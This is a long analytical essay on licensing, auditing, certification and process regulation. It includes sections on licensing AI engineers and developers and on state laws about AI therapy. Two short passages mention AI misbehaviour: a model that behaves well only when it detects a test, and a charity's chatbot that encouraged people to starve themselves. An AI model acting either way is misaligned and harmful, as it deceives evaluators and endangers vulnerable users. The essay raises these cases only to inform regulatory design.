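Licensing midwives probably worked because many midwives had no training, a mistake could kill, and simple precautions were known to help, such as washing hands to prevent infection and recognising complications in order to call a doctor. The laws also regulated a market that had been open to anyone, whereas most modern changes add requirements to an occupation that already has some, so there is less incompetence to remove. Stricter licensing seems more likely to raise prices without improving quality when customers can judge much of the work themselves, or when the required training has little to do with the danger.

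Besides testing entrants, a licensing system disciplines licence holders through rules, inspections and the power to revoke licences. New York City required midwives to let officials inspect their homes and equipment at any time, and several states banned midwives from using forceps. Anderson and colleagues estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 9% in towns and cities but by less than 4% in rural areas, where the effect was not statistically significant. Enforcement was reportedly much stricter in urban areas. This suggests that discipline mattered, although urban and rural areas differed in other ways too.

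An entry test shows that someone can do good work, but it cannot ensure that they do it for every client. The 28% of Swiss dentists who recommended unnecessary fillings were all qualified. Licensing boards could discipline such dentists, but they rely heavily on complaints, and a patient who does not know that her filling was unnecessary will not complain about it. To find faults that customers miss, a board would need to inspect work itself or send test patients, as the Swiss researchers did.

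### Licences for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine. She opens with the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and hospitals used some on patients. One review examined 62 tools for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames basic engineering errors, such as bad data, and the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate hospitals.

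Under her proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence from a new federal board. Engineers would have to complete standardised training, show they were competent and follow technical and ethical standards. A tribunal could suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who did not meet these requirements. Anyone harmed by an AI product, customer or not, could also sue its engineers for malpractice, and a contract could not remove this right.

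This duty to outsiders makes licensing very different from rules that only help users choose better products. Sharma also expects licences to give engineers some power over their employers. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see so many patients that her care becomes negligent. Similarly, an engineer could refuse to release an untested model because she might lose her licence for releasing it.

The most serious objection is that AI engineers have no agreed body of good practice. For this reason, the legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold them to a professional standard. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that even incomplete standards can prohibit the worst behaviour. In her view, a young field needs professional institutions in order to develop standards.

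She is probably right about some basic errors. Engineers broadly agree, for example, that they should not test a model on data it saw in training. This rule is like telling midwives to wash their hands. But nobody has found a comparable precaution against a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, so an exam cannot check whether engineers know one, and an early standard might preserve a bad guess.

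The malpractice standard makes this problem worse. A court can find a whole industry careless in an ordinary negligence case, but in a malpractice case it normally defers to what competent members of the profession do. Sharma sees this deference as useful protection for careful engineers, who might otherwise lose cases because jurors did not understand their work. But if every leading developer releases models after a few weeks of testing, an engineer who does the same has followed the custom. The standard would protect the public well only if the profession set its rules independently of the companies that employ most of its leading members.

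Sharma recognises that professions can also use licences to exclude competitors. She notes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. To counter this, she proposes giving half of the board's seats to people who do not practise AI engineering and leaving enforcement to a separate agency. She also wants the government to fund the board well, because state medical boards are often "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded". These safeguards would help, but the board would still depend on practising engineers to tell it which requirements were necessary.

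Individual licences also fit badly with work done by large teams. Sharma responds with an example from civil engineering. In 1981, a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The engineers had divided the design between them, but their professional society held that the engineer who approved the final design with his seal was responsible for all of it. An AI engineer who approved a product could likewise be held responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

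A structural engineer can recalculate the loads before she seals a drawing. Nobody can read everything that goes into a large AI model, and AI models now do a growing share of the engineering. An engineer who approved that work would often have to rely on other AI models to check it. Her signature would make her accountable, but would be much weaker evidence of quality than a seal on a drawing.

The proposal also fails to cover some risks that arise before a model is released. Sharma would exempt research from licensing, on the grounds that researchers are not building products for the public. This is reasonable for a medical chatbot that could harm only its users, but thieves could steal a dangerous model while a company is still studying it.

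### Licences for AI developers

Governments could instead license the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence if a company broke safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation that included licences for companies developing advanced general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. American and European laws on frontier developers have so far required them to plan, report and disclose, but not to hold a licence.

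Licensing companies avoids some of the problems of licensing individuals. The company answers for everything its teams and its AI models do, so nobody has to decide which engineer was responsible. The regulator also does not need an agreed syllabus. It can make the licence depend on the company's own plan for its risks, though it still has to judge whether the plan is good.

The danger of protecting incumbents is greater, though. Friedman would have been suspicious of a licensing proposal from Altman, whose company would have been among the first to get a licence. A large developer can spread the cost of an application over billions of dollars in revenue, while a new one may run out of money before it gets an answer. Sharma objects that company licences would also concentrate talent in the biggest companies, whereas engineers could take personal licences to a start-up. Requiring licences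 only above a capability threshold would spare most small companies, but not those trying to compete with the leaders.

The evidence from other occupations supports licensing AI developers less than it first seems to, because licensing helped most clearly by excluding or training the least competent of many small sellers. Frontier AI has only a few companies, and they already employ some of the most skilled people in the field. An entry test would exclude few developers, so most of the benefit would have to come from setting and enforcing the licence's conditions.

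Withdrawing a licence is so severe a penalty that it is hard to use. When a medical board suspends one doctor, her patients can go elsewhere. Shutting down a developer whose models ran in thousands of businesses would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong, and the developer would know that the regulator was reluctant to do it. Licensing each new model would give the regulator a more credible threat, because it could refuse the next release while customers kept using the existing model.

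### When an AI system does licensed work

AI systems also give advice that people may give only with a licence, and several American states have passed laws about AI therapy. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000. Nevada passed similar restrictions the same year. Utah instead allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI.

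Sharma describes how an American eating disorder charity's chatbot began encouraging people to starve themselves. Someone in a crisis is badly placed to judge such advice and may never connect it with later harm, which is an argument for a ban.

But a ban can help some clients and harm others, as in Shapiro's model. It protects a client who would otherwise have replaced a good therapist with a bad chatbot. A client who cannot afford a therapist may get no help, or may confide in a general-purpose chatbot, which could give worse advice than a specialised product would have. The Illinois law applies most clearly to companies that offer or advertise therapy, and it is less clear how far it covers general-purpose chatbots that users treat as therapists.

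A state could instead let AI systems qualify for a licence, but the exams it gives people would be a poor test, because an AI system's success at one task is weak evidence that it can do another. A person who passes a medical exam can usually also read a patient's records and write sensible notes. Sharma reports that AI models have done very well on medical exams but still failed to produce accurate, useful notes from health records.

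AI systems are easier to test than human therapists because a regulator can test the same system thousands of times before any client uses it. The regulator could simulate conversations with people who are suicidal or have an eating disorder, and have experienced therapists rate the replies. Sharma mentions an AI system for diagnosing common mental disorders that British authorities approved as a medical device, which is closer to product regulation than to a professional licence. Simulated conversations could catch dangerous replies, but they would reveal much less about whether months of talking with the system leave people better off. Measuring that would require following real users over time and comparing them with people who got other help or none.

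## When do auditors and certifiers report the truth?

Governments and customers often rely on private auditors and certifiers to check what they cannot check themselves. In most of these markets, the firm being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Auditors may therefore lose clients by reporting bad news and attract them by being known as lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) list company accounts, food safety, timber and carbon offsets among the fields that use such auditors. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

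### How a certifier can profit from revealing little

Even an honest certifier may tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier without competitors can maximize its profit by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

Suppose goods are worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. Each seller knows what her own good is worth, but buyers don't. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average value, 50, for any good.

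If a certifier publishes the exact value of each good it tests, its most profitable fee is 25. Only sellers whose goods are worth more than 50 then have them tested. Buyers work out that the untested goods are worth 25 on average and pay that, so a seller whose good is worth exactly 50 is left with 25 with or without the test. Half of the sellers pay the fee, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market.

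Suppose instead that the certifier gives the same seal to everyone who pays, and that buyers assume a good without a seal is worthless. Every seller then needs a seal. A good with one sells for the average value, 50, so the certifier can charge almost 50. It earns nearly four times as much as before, although buyers have learned nothing. If some goods were dangerous, and so worth less than nothing to buyers, the certifier would earn more by refusing to certify them, which is why it applies the minimal standard.

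The example depends on buyers distrusting goods without a seal, and a good seller cannot reassure them because only the certifier can test her product. Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, since a rival could offer the best sellers a more informative test. The example also assumes that sellers cannot improve their goods. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose quality and finds that a certifier raises quality, but not to the level that sellers would provide if buyers were fully informed.

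Nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when quality depends on the producer's effort, a certifier has to reveal something to make that effort worthwhile.

Many certificates show only that a product passed. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests the safety of electrical products, typically keep the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label also shows only that an appliance met a standard. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires large appliances to carry a label with their expected energy cost. A government that makes certification compulsory can therefore insist on more detail than certifiers would choose to give.

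### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to hire a certified audit firm every year. The auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards looked strong on paper, since no firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

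Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy one for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The plants' owners sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

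Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half of them for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
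3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system. For particulates, which are tiny particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. They also reported ordinary passes for some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing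 a reading cost less than taking one. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 56% in the re-checks and 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports.

The new system reduced these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

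Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

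The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the excess was less than 50%. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

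Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But it cannot have been the only incentive, because doing the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making them up, and the highest and lowest rates of pay differed by only 17,500. Auditors who did the work probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their certification.

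The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. But it lasted only two years, and they warn that the staff who did the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Company accounts

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services, so Andersen risked losing both sources of income if it challenged the accounts.

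Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects samples of their audits and can fine them. It also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. But companies still paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, an idea Congress did not adopt.

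American company audits therefore provide some evidence on whether public inspection helps when the client still pays the auditor. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some faced inspection by the board, while others did not because their governments had refused to let it inspect audit firms in their countries. Auditors who faced inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

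Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections of their auditors began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study measures false accounts directly, and auditors may have issued some of the extra warnings to protect themselves. Still, investors' reactions and auditors' own reports both suggest that audits improved.

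Inspections work less well if auditors know which files the inspectors will open. Staff at KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the firm's audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, and reviewed some of those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

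### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mainly charged borrowers. Before the financial crisis, a bank bundling mortgages into securities could approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating. The agencies it turned down earned little. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

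Those ratings could have been honest mistakes, since many people with no fees at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that give better evidence of bias. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams within one agency judged complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged borrowers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

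In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which rating agencies would be paid upfront. This reduced the penalty for an unwelcome rating, but the borrower could still choose which agency to approach next time.

### Privacy seals on websites

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from organisations that certified their privacy practices. The best known was TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

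Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without a TRUSTe seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs that the sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Among about half a million popular websites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of those with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

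A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had TRUSTe's seal. A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' own descriptions of their practices, so a dubious site could get a seal fairly easily. TRUSTe reported that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

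TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, stating that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It could also have objected that its rules did not forbid most of what SiteAdvisor measured. For example, a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. But Edelman argues that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so a site could be trusted for practices that the certifier had never tested.

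TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 61 that TRUSTe had certified by July 1998, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were untrustworthy. This comparison assumes that each site behaved in earlier years as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. The FTC (2015) accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. The company settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

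A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified but did better. SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample as untrustworthy, though 287 is too few to be confident that these sites were better than average. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles complaints about businesses. But its checks were slow, it had issued only 631 certificates, and it eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

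### What an ISO 9001 certificate attests

Even an accurate certificate of process may reveal little about the product. To certify a company under ISO 9001, an outside auditor checks that it has set quality objectives, follows its own procedures and corrects the problems it finds, but the company chooses the objectives. Richard Buetow, who directed quality at Motorola, joked that a maker of concrete life jackets could be certified as long as it followed its documented procedures.

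The standard now requires companies to monitor customer satisfaction, which would soon expose the life jackets but would do much less to expose an unnecessary filling. A company with a certified system can also hide fraud, as a French company did when it filled breast implants with unapproved silicone.

Companies with ISO 9001 certificates tend to perform well. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

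*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the US* (2005) found that companies' financial performance improved after they earned their first certificate in the ISO 9000 series, which includes ISO 9001. The size and timing of the improvement depended on the comparison group, but the improvement was clear after three years with every group.

These studies do not show that certified companies made better products. Higher sales could come from customers who demand a certificate from every supplier. Well-managed companies may also find certification easier to get, in which case the certificate identifies good management without causing it. Such a certificate would still help buyers choose between suppliers, but this would be a poor reason for a government to make every supplier get certified. Of these outcomes, injuries are the closest to a quality that buyers cannot observe, and the improvement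 in injuries was small.

### What made some audits more informative?

The table compares the incentives of the examiners in four of these markets.

| | Who chose the examiner | Who paid | Who re-checked | What a false report could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | Certification, but only on paper |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A common pool | Engineering colleges | A third of the top fee, and possibly certification |
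| US company accounts after 2002 | The company's directors | The company | A public board | Fines or a ban |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The borrower | The borrower | No outside body | Mainly reputation |
| TRUSTe | The website | The website | No outside body | Little, until the FTC's case |

A simple formula shows how these features work together. Let *k* be what an auditor saves by not doing the work, *b* the future business that leniency brings, *r* the chance that someone exposes a false report and *L* what the auditor then loses. A selfish auditor will report honestly only if

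*r* × *L* > *k* + *b*.

In Gujarat, *k* was about 26,000 rupees. Suppose leniency under the old system secured another year's fee (*b*) of 24,000 rupees, and the chance of exposure was 2%. Honesty would be worthwhile only if an exposed auditor lost more than 2.5 million rupees. Random assignment reduces *b* to roughly zero. If re-checks also raise the chance of exposure to 20%, a loss of 130,000 rupees is enough. An auditor earned about that much from three audits under the new system.

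Higher pay does little without the other changes. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor whom nobody checks can keep a larger fee or share it with the client. But when someone does check, a profitable fee gives the auditor more to lose. Company audits and BBBOnLine suggest that auditors and certifiers paid by their clients can still report honestly, as long as someone looks carefully at the facts. I therefore expect re-checks to matter more than who pays, although the Gujarat experiment cannot settle this.

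What the auditor publishes matters too. Gujarat's reports gave the regulator individual readings that the colleges could repeat, while TRUSTe's seal gave visitors nothing comparable to check. But if findings are published, firms may hide problems that they would otherwise discuss with an auditor. The American audit board deals with this by publishing faults in individual audits but keeping its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

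An audit is easier to check when a second examiner can repeat the measurement. A college can take another sample of wastewater, but an examiner checking an audit of how an AI developer handled its test failures would need access to the same internal records the auditor used.

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Auditors sell credibility, so a false report should damage their business even if no regulator punishes it. Andersen's case seems to support this. Clients left the firm in 2002 and it collapsed within months, but it was also criminally charged with destroying Enron documents, so the effect of reputation is hard to isolate.

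But the threat of that collapse had not kept Andersen's auditors honest. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to give up the client to protect its reputation. The partners who handled the account, however, had much more to lose personally if Enron left.

Rating agencies had even more reputation to protect, and few competitors. Their ratings of mortgage securities failed publicly, yet the same three agencies still dominate the market, partly because many investors follow rules that refer to ratings. TRUSTe's early members included well-known companies, which gave its seal a good name that later, less trustworthy members could exploit. Edelman suggests that some users are slow to realise that a seal is uninformative, or never do, so a certifier can keep selling it.

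Reputation also encourages honest reporting only if somebody eventually discovers the truth. Investors found out about Enron and the mortgage securities because they lost money. Someone who gets junk mail may never trace it to a particular website, and a villager downstream of a factory cannot tell which auditor understated its pollution.

Reputation had some effect in Gujarat, where the regulator dealt with the same audit firms year after year. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some auditors performed well even under the old system. These auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients incurred fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that these auditors used their good name to shield selected clients from the regulator's scrutiny, which would mean that a reputation for honesty was valuable partly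 because it could protect polluters.

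## What happened where regulators relied on producers' processes?

Regulators have relied on producers' processes in industries including chicken slaughter and aircraft manufacture. Some of these rules reduced harm, but under others, firms did poor work while the paperwork they showed officials looked good. Meat has the longest series of measurements because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) kept testing the product after it began regulating plants' safety plans.

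### Meat

The USDA describes four parts to its 1996 rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*. Every meat and poultry plant must have a hazard-analysis plan and written cleaning procedures. Slaughter plants must also test for ordinary *E. coli*, which shows whether faeces have touched the meat. Slaughter plants and plants that grind raw meat must meet the rule's limits on *Salmonella*.

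*Management-Based Regulation* describes the steps of a hazard analysis. A chicken plant might go through them like this:

1. It draws a flow chart of everything that happens to a bird in the plant and lists what could go wrong at each stage. For example, bacteria could multiply if a carcass stays warm for too long.
2. It identifies critical control points, the stages where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The chiller is one.
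3. It sets a limit for each point, such as the highest temperature a carcass may have when it leaves the chiller.
4. It decides how and how often staff will check the limit, and they record every reading.
5. It writes down what staff will do when a reading goes over the limit. They have to find and remove the cause, prevent a repeat and keep the affected meat off the market.
6. It checks whether the plan as a whole is working.

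The government does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records at any time.

The *Salmonella* limits were a product rule on top of this process rule. The USDA based the limit for each kind of meat on how common the bacteria were nationally, and for ground beef it was 7.5% of samples. If a plant failed three sets of tests in a row, the USDA would withdraw its inspectors, and a plant cannot legally sell meat without inspection.

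Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, soon failed two sets of *Salmonella* tests. In the first set, 47% of the samples contained the bacteria. In the second, 20.8% did, although the company said its own tests of parallel samples gave 7.5%. When it was about to fail a third time, the USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued.

The company won in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), where the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the USDA had no power to enforce the *Salmonella* limit. The law let the department act against meat prepared in "insanitary conditions", and the company argued that the bacteria had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought. The USDA tested only the meat that left the plant, so it could not tell how much contamination the plant had added. The judges also noted that *Salmonella* does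 not make raw meat illegal to sell, because normal cooking kills it.

The court objected to this product test because it also measured the suppliers' processes. It did not object to using a product test as evidence about a plant's own process. A regulator whose legal powers cover only conditions inside the plant has to care which company let the bacteria in, even though a shopper has no reason to.

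After the ruling, the USDA could no longer close a plant just for exceeding the limit. It kept testing, and said it would review a grinding plant's whole safety system in depth if the plant failed two sets of tests, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. The USDA thus came to use the tests to decide which plants' processes to examine.

*Management-Based Regulation* cites in-depth reviews from 2000 and 2001 that found significant violations in 44 of 47 meat and poultry plants. In 42 cases the hazard analysis was incomplete. The USDA had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, and had too little expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The FDA supervised fish processors even less, visiting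 once a year and looking at one product line. On about half of these visits the line was not running, so the inspector could only read the records.

Despite these weaknesses, contamination fell. The USDA's early samples showed reductions in *Salmonella* of about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. In chickens raised for meat, the share of positive samples halved to 10.2%, according to AVMA's *Salmonella declines since HACCP implementation* (2001). Williams, Ebel and colleagues summarised more than 650,000 samples from 2000 to 2018 in *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (2020). They found that contamination fell overall, though the size and direction of the change varied between products and periods, and they could not identify the cause.

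The effect on illness is much less clear. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, used hospital records from 1991 to 2004 to see whether the trend changed when the rule took effect. Their estimates imply that hospitalisations of older people with *Salmonella* infections fell by roughly 5% a year both before and after 1997, which gives no sign that the rule improved the national trend. The decline sped up on the Pacific coast and stopped in the region that includes Alabama and Tennessee. The study had no comparison group, however, so hospitalisations might have risen without the rule.

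Critics of tighter limits later argued that *Salmonella* in chickens had fallen by about 60% without any change in human illness, as WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness?* reports. The USDA replied that a rise in illness from other foods could hide a benefit from cleaner chicken. As of 2013, the USDA had also not yet set a limit for chicken parts, which is how most Americans buy chicken. That year, 3.9% of whole chickens tested positive, but a 2012 survey had found *Salmonella* in about 24% of parts, according to *Incidence and Trends of Infection with Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food*. This looks like the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which people put their effort into whatever is measured, although cutting up a chicken can also spread bacteria and so could explain some of the difference.

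The planning rule may have lacked a ban on selling contaminated meat. The USDA treats *E. coli* O157, a strain that can cause kidney failure, as an adulterant in raw beef, so a plant may not sell beef contaminated with it. *Trends in foodborne outbreaks and outbreak-associated illnesses using a Bayesian trend model* (Bazaco, Batz and colleagues, 2026) compared 1998–2003 with 2014–2018. Illnesses in O157 outbreaks linked to meat fell by about 51 a year, while illnesses in *Salmonella* outbreaks linked to meat and poultry rose by about 318 a year, with a wide margin of error (69 to 665).

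Plants had to plan for both hazards, which suggests the ban made a difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because a few large outbreaks can dominate the figures and laboratories have become better at linking scattered cases. In 2024 the USDA proposed a similar ban on raw poultry with high levels of the most dangerous *Salmonella* strains, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Toxic chemicals

The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is a purer planning rule, because companies do not have to carry out their plans. They must trace where the chemicals go in their plants, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. The plans are confidential, so neighbours cannot use them to pressure a factory.

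In the survey mentioned earlier, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of their projects. This is weak evidence, because the facilities were reporting on themselves, one small project was enough to count, and some facilities would have made the changes anyway. The state reported that companies used 41% less of the chemicals in 1999 than in 1990 and that toxic emissions fell by 87%, more than the national average. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states without comparable programmes also beat the average.

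A better test compares many factories with and without a planning rule. Fourteen states had adopted such rules, which let Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, make this comparison with data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants under the rules were more likely to change their production so that it created less toxic waste. They also reduced their toxic releases by more than comparable plants did. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report her estimate of the difference as nearly 60,000 pounds.

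*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that state and federal pollution-prevention programmes affected toxic releases. Both studies measure what plants reported, and a total in pounds counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. A plant can also avoid a planning rule by keeping its use of a chemical just below the threshold. Coglianese and Nash warn that this may do little to reduce overall risk.

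Bennear's result is still the best evidence that a planning duty can change what a factory releases. The conditions were favourable. Chemicals cost money, so companies often had their own reason to use less of them. The US government also required large plants to publish their toxic releases every year, so managers, neighbours and researchers could all see the totals, although nobody limited them.

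Other attempts to improve companies' environmental management had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. These factories reported greater improvements in energy use, recycling and spills than factories without such systems, but no significant difference in regulated air and water emissions. In a voluntary programme for metal-finishing companies, many of the improvements participants reported had happened before the programme began.

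The effect of a management system is also hard to separate from the effect of the managers who run it. Research found that paper mills whose managers were committed to environmental protection polluted less. If that commitment is what reduces pollution, a law that requires only the system may produce little more than documents. The biggest environmental improvements also tend to require expensive equipment, which a company rarely buys just because it has written a plan. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the "mainstay" of environmental protection.

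### Biological medicines

For most of the twentieth century, American law regulated vaccines and similar medicines through the factories that made them. In 1901, 13 children in St Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them a diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of a horse that turned out to have tetanus. The next year, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which barred companies from selling vaccines, serums and antitoxins across state lines unless a licensed establishment had made them. Inspectors could arrive without warning, and a licence covered only the products it named.

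Congress had a good reason to license the factory as well as the product. A chemist can identify a simple drug such as aspirin and measure its purity, but an antitoxin was a complicated mixture from a living animal. A small change in how a company made it could alter it in ways that no laboratory could then detect. People in the industry later summed this up as "the process is the product".

Testing the final product was especially unreliable for rare contamination. If one dose in 200 contains live virus, a test of 20 doses will miss it about 90% of the time. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories sold polio vaccine in which some of the virus was still alive. The vaccine paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. Cutter had found live virus in other batches and thrown them away, but it had to report only on the batches it wanted to sell, so officials did not know that its method was unreliable. The government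 then required manufacturers to report on every batch and to show that they could make several good ones in a row.

By the 1990s, companies were using genetically modified cells to make some of these medicines, including hormones and antibodies, and chemists could now determine much of the structure of these proteins. In 1996 the FDA dropped the separate factory licence for the best-understood products. It also let companies that changed their process use laboratory comparisons to show that the medicine was still equivalent, often without new clinical trials. In 1997 Congress replaced the two licences with a single one for all biological medicines. Since 2010, companies have been able to win approval for a biosimilar, a close copy of another firm's medicine, largely by showing how similar the two products are, even though they are made by different processes.

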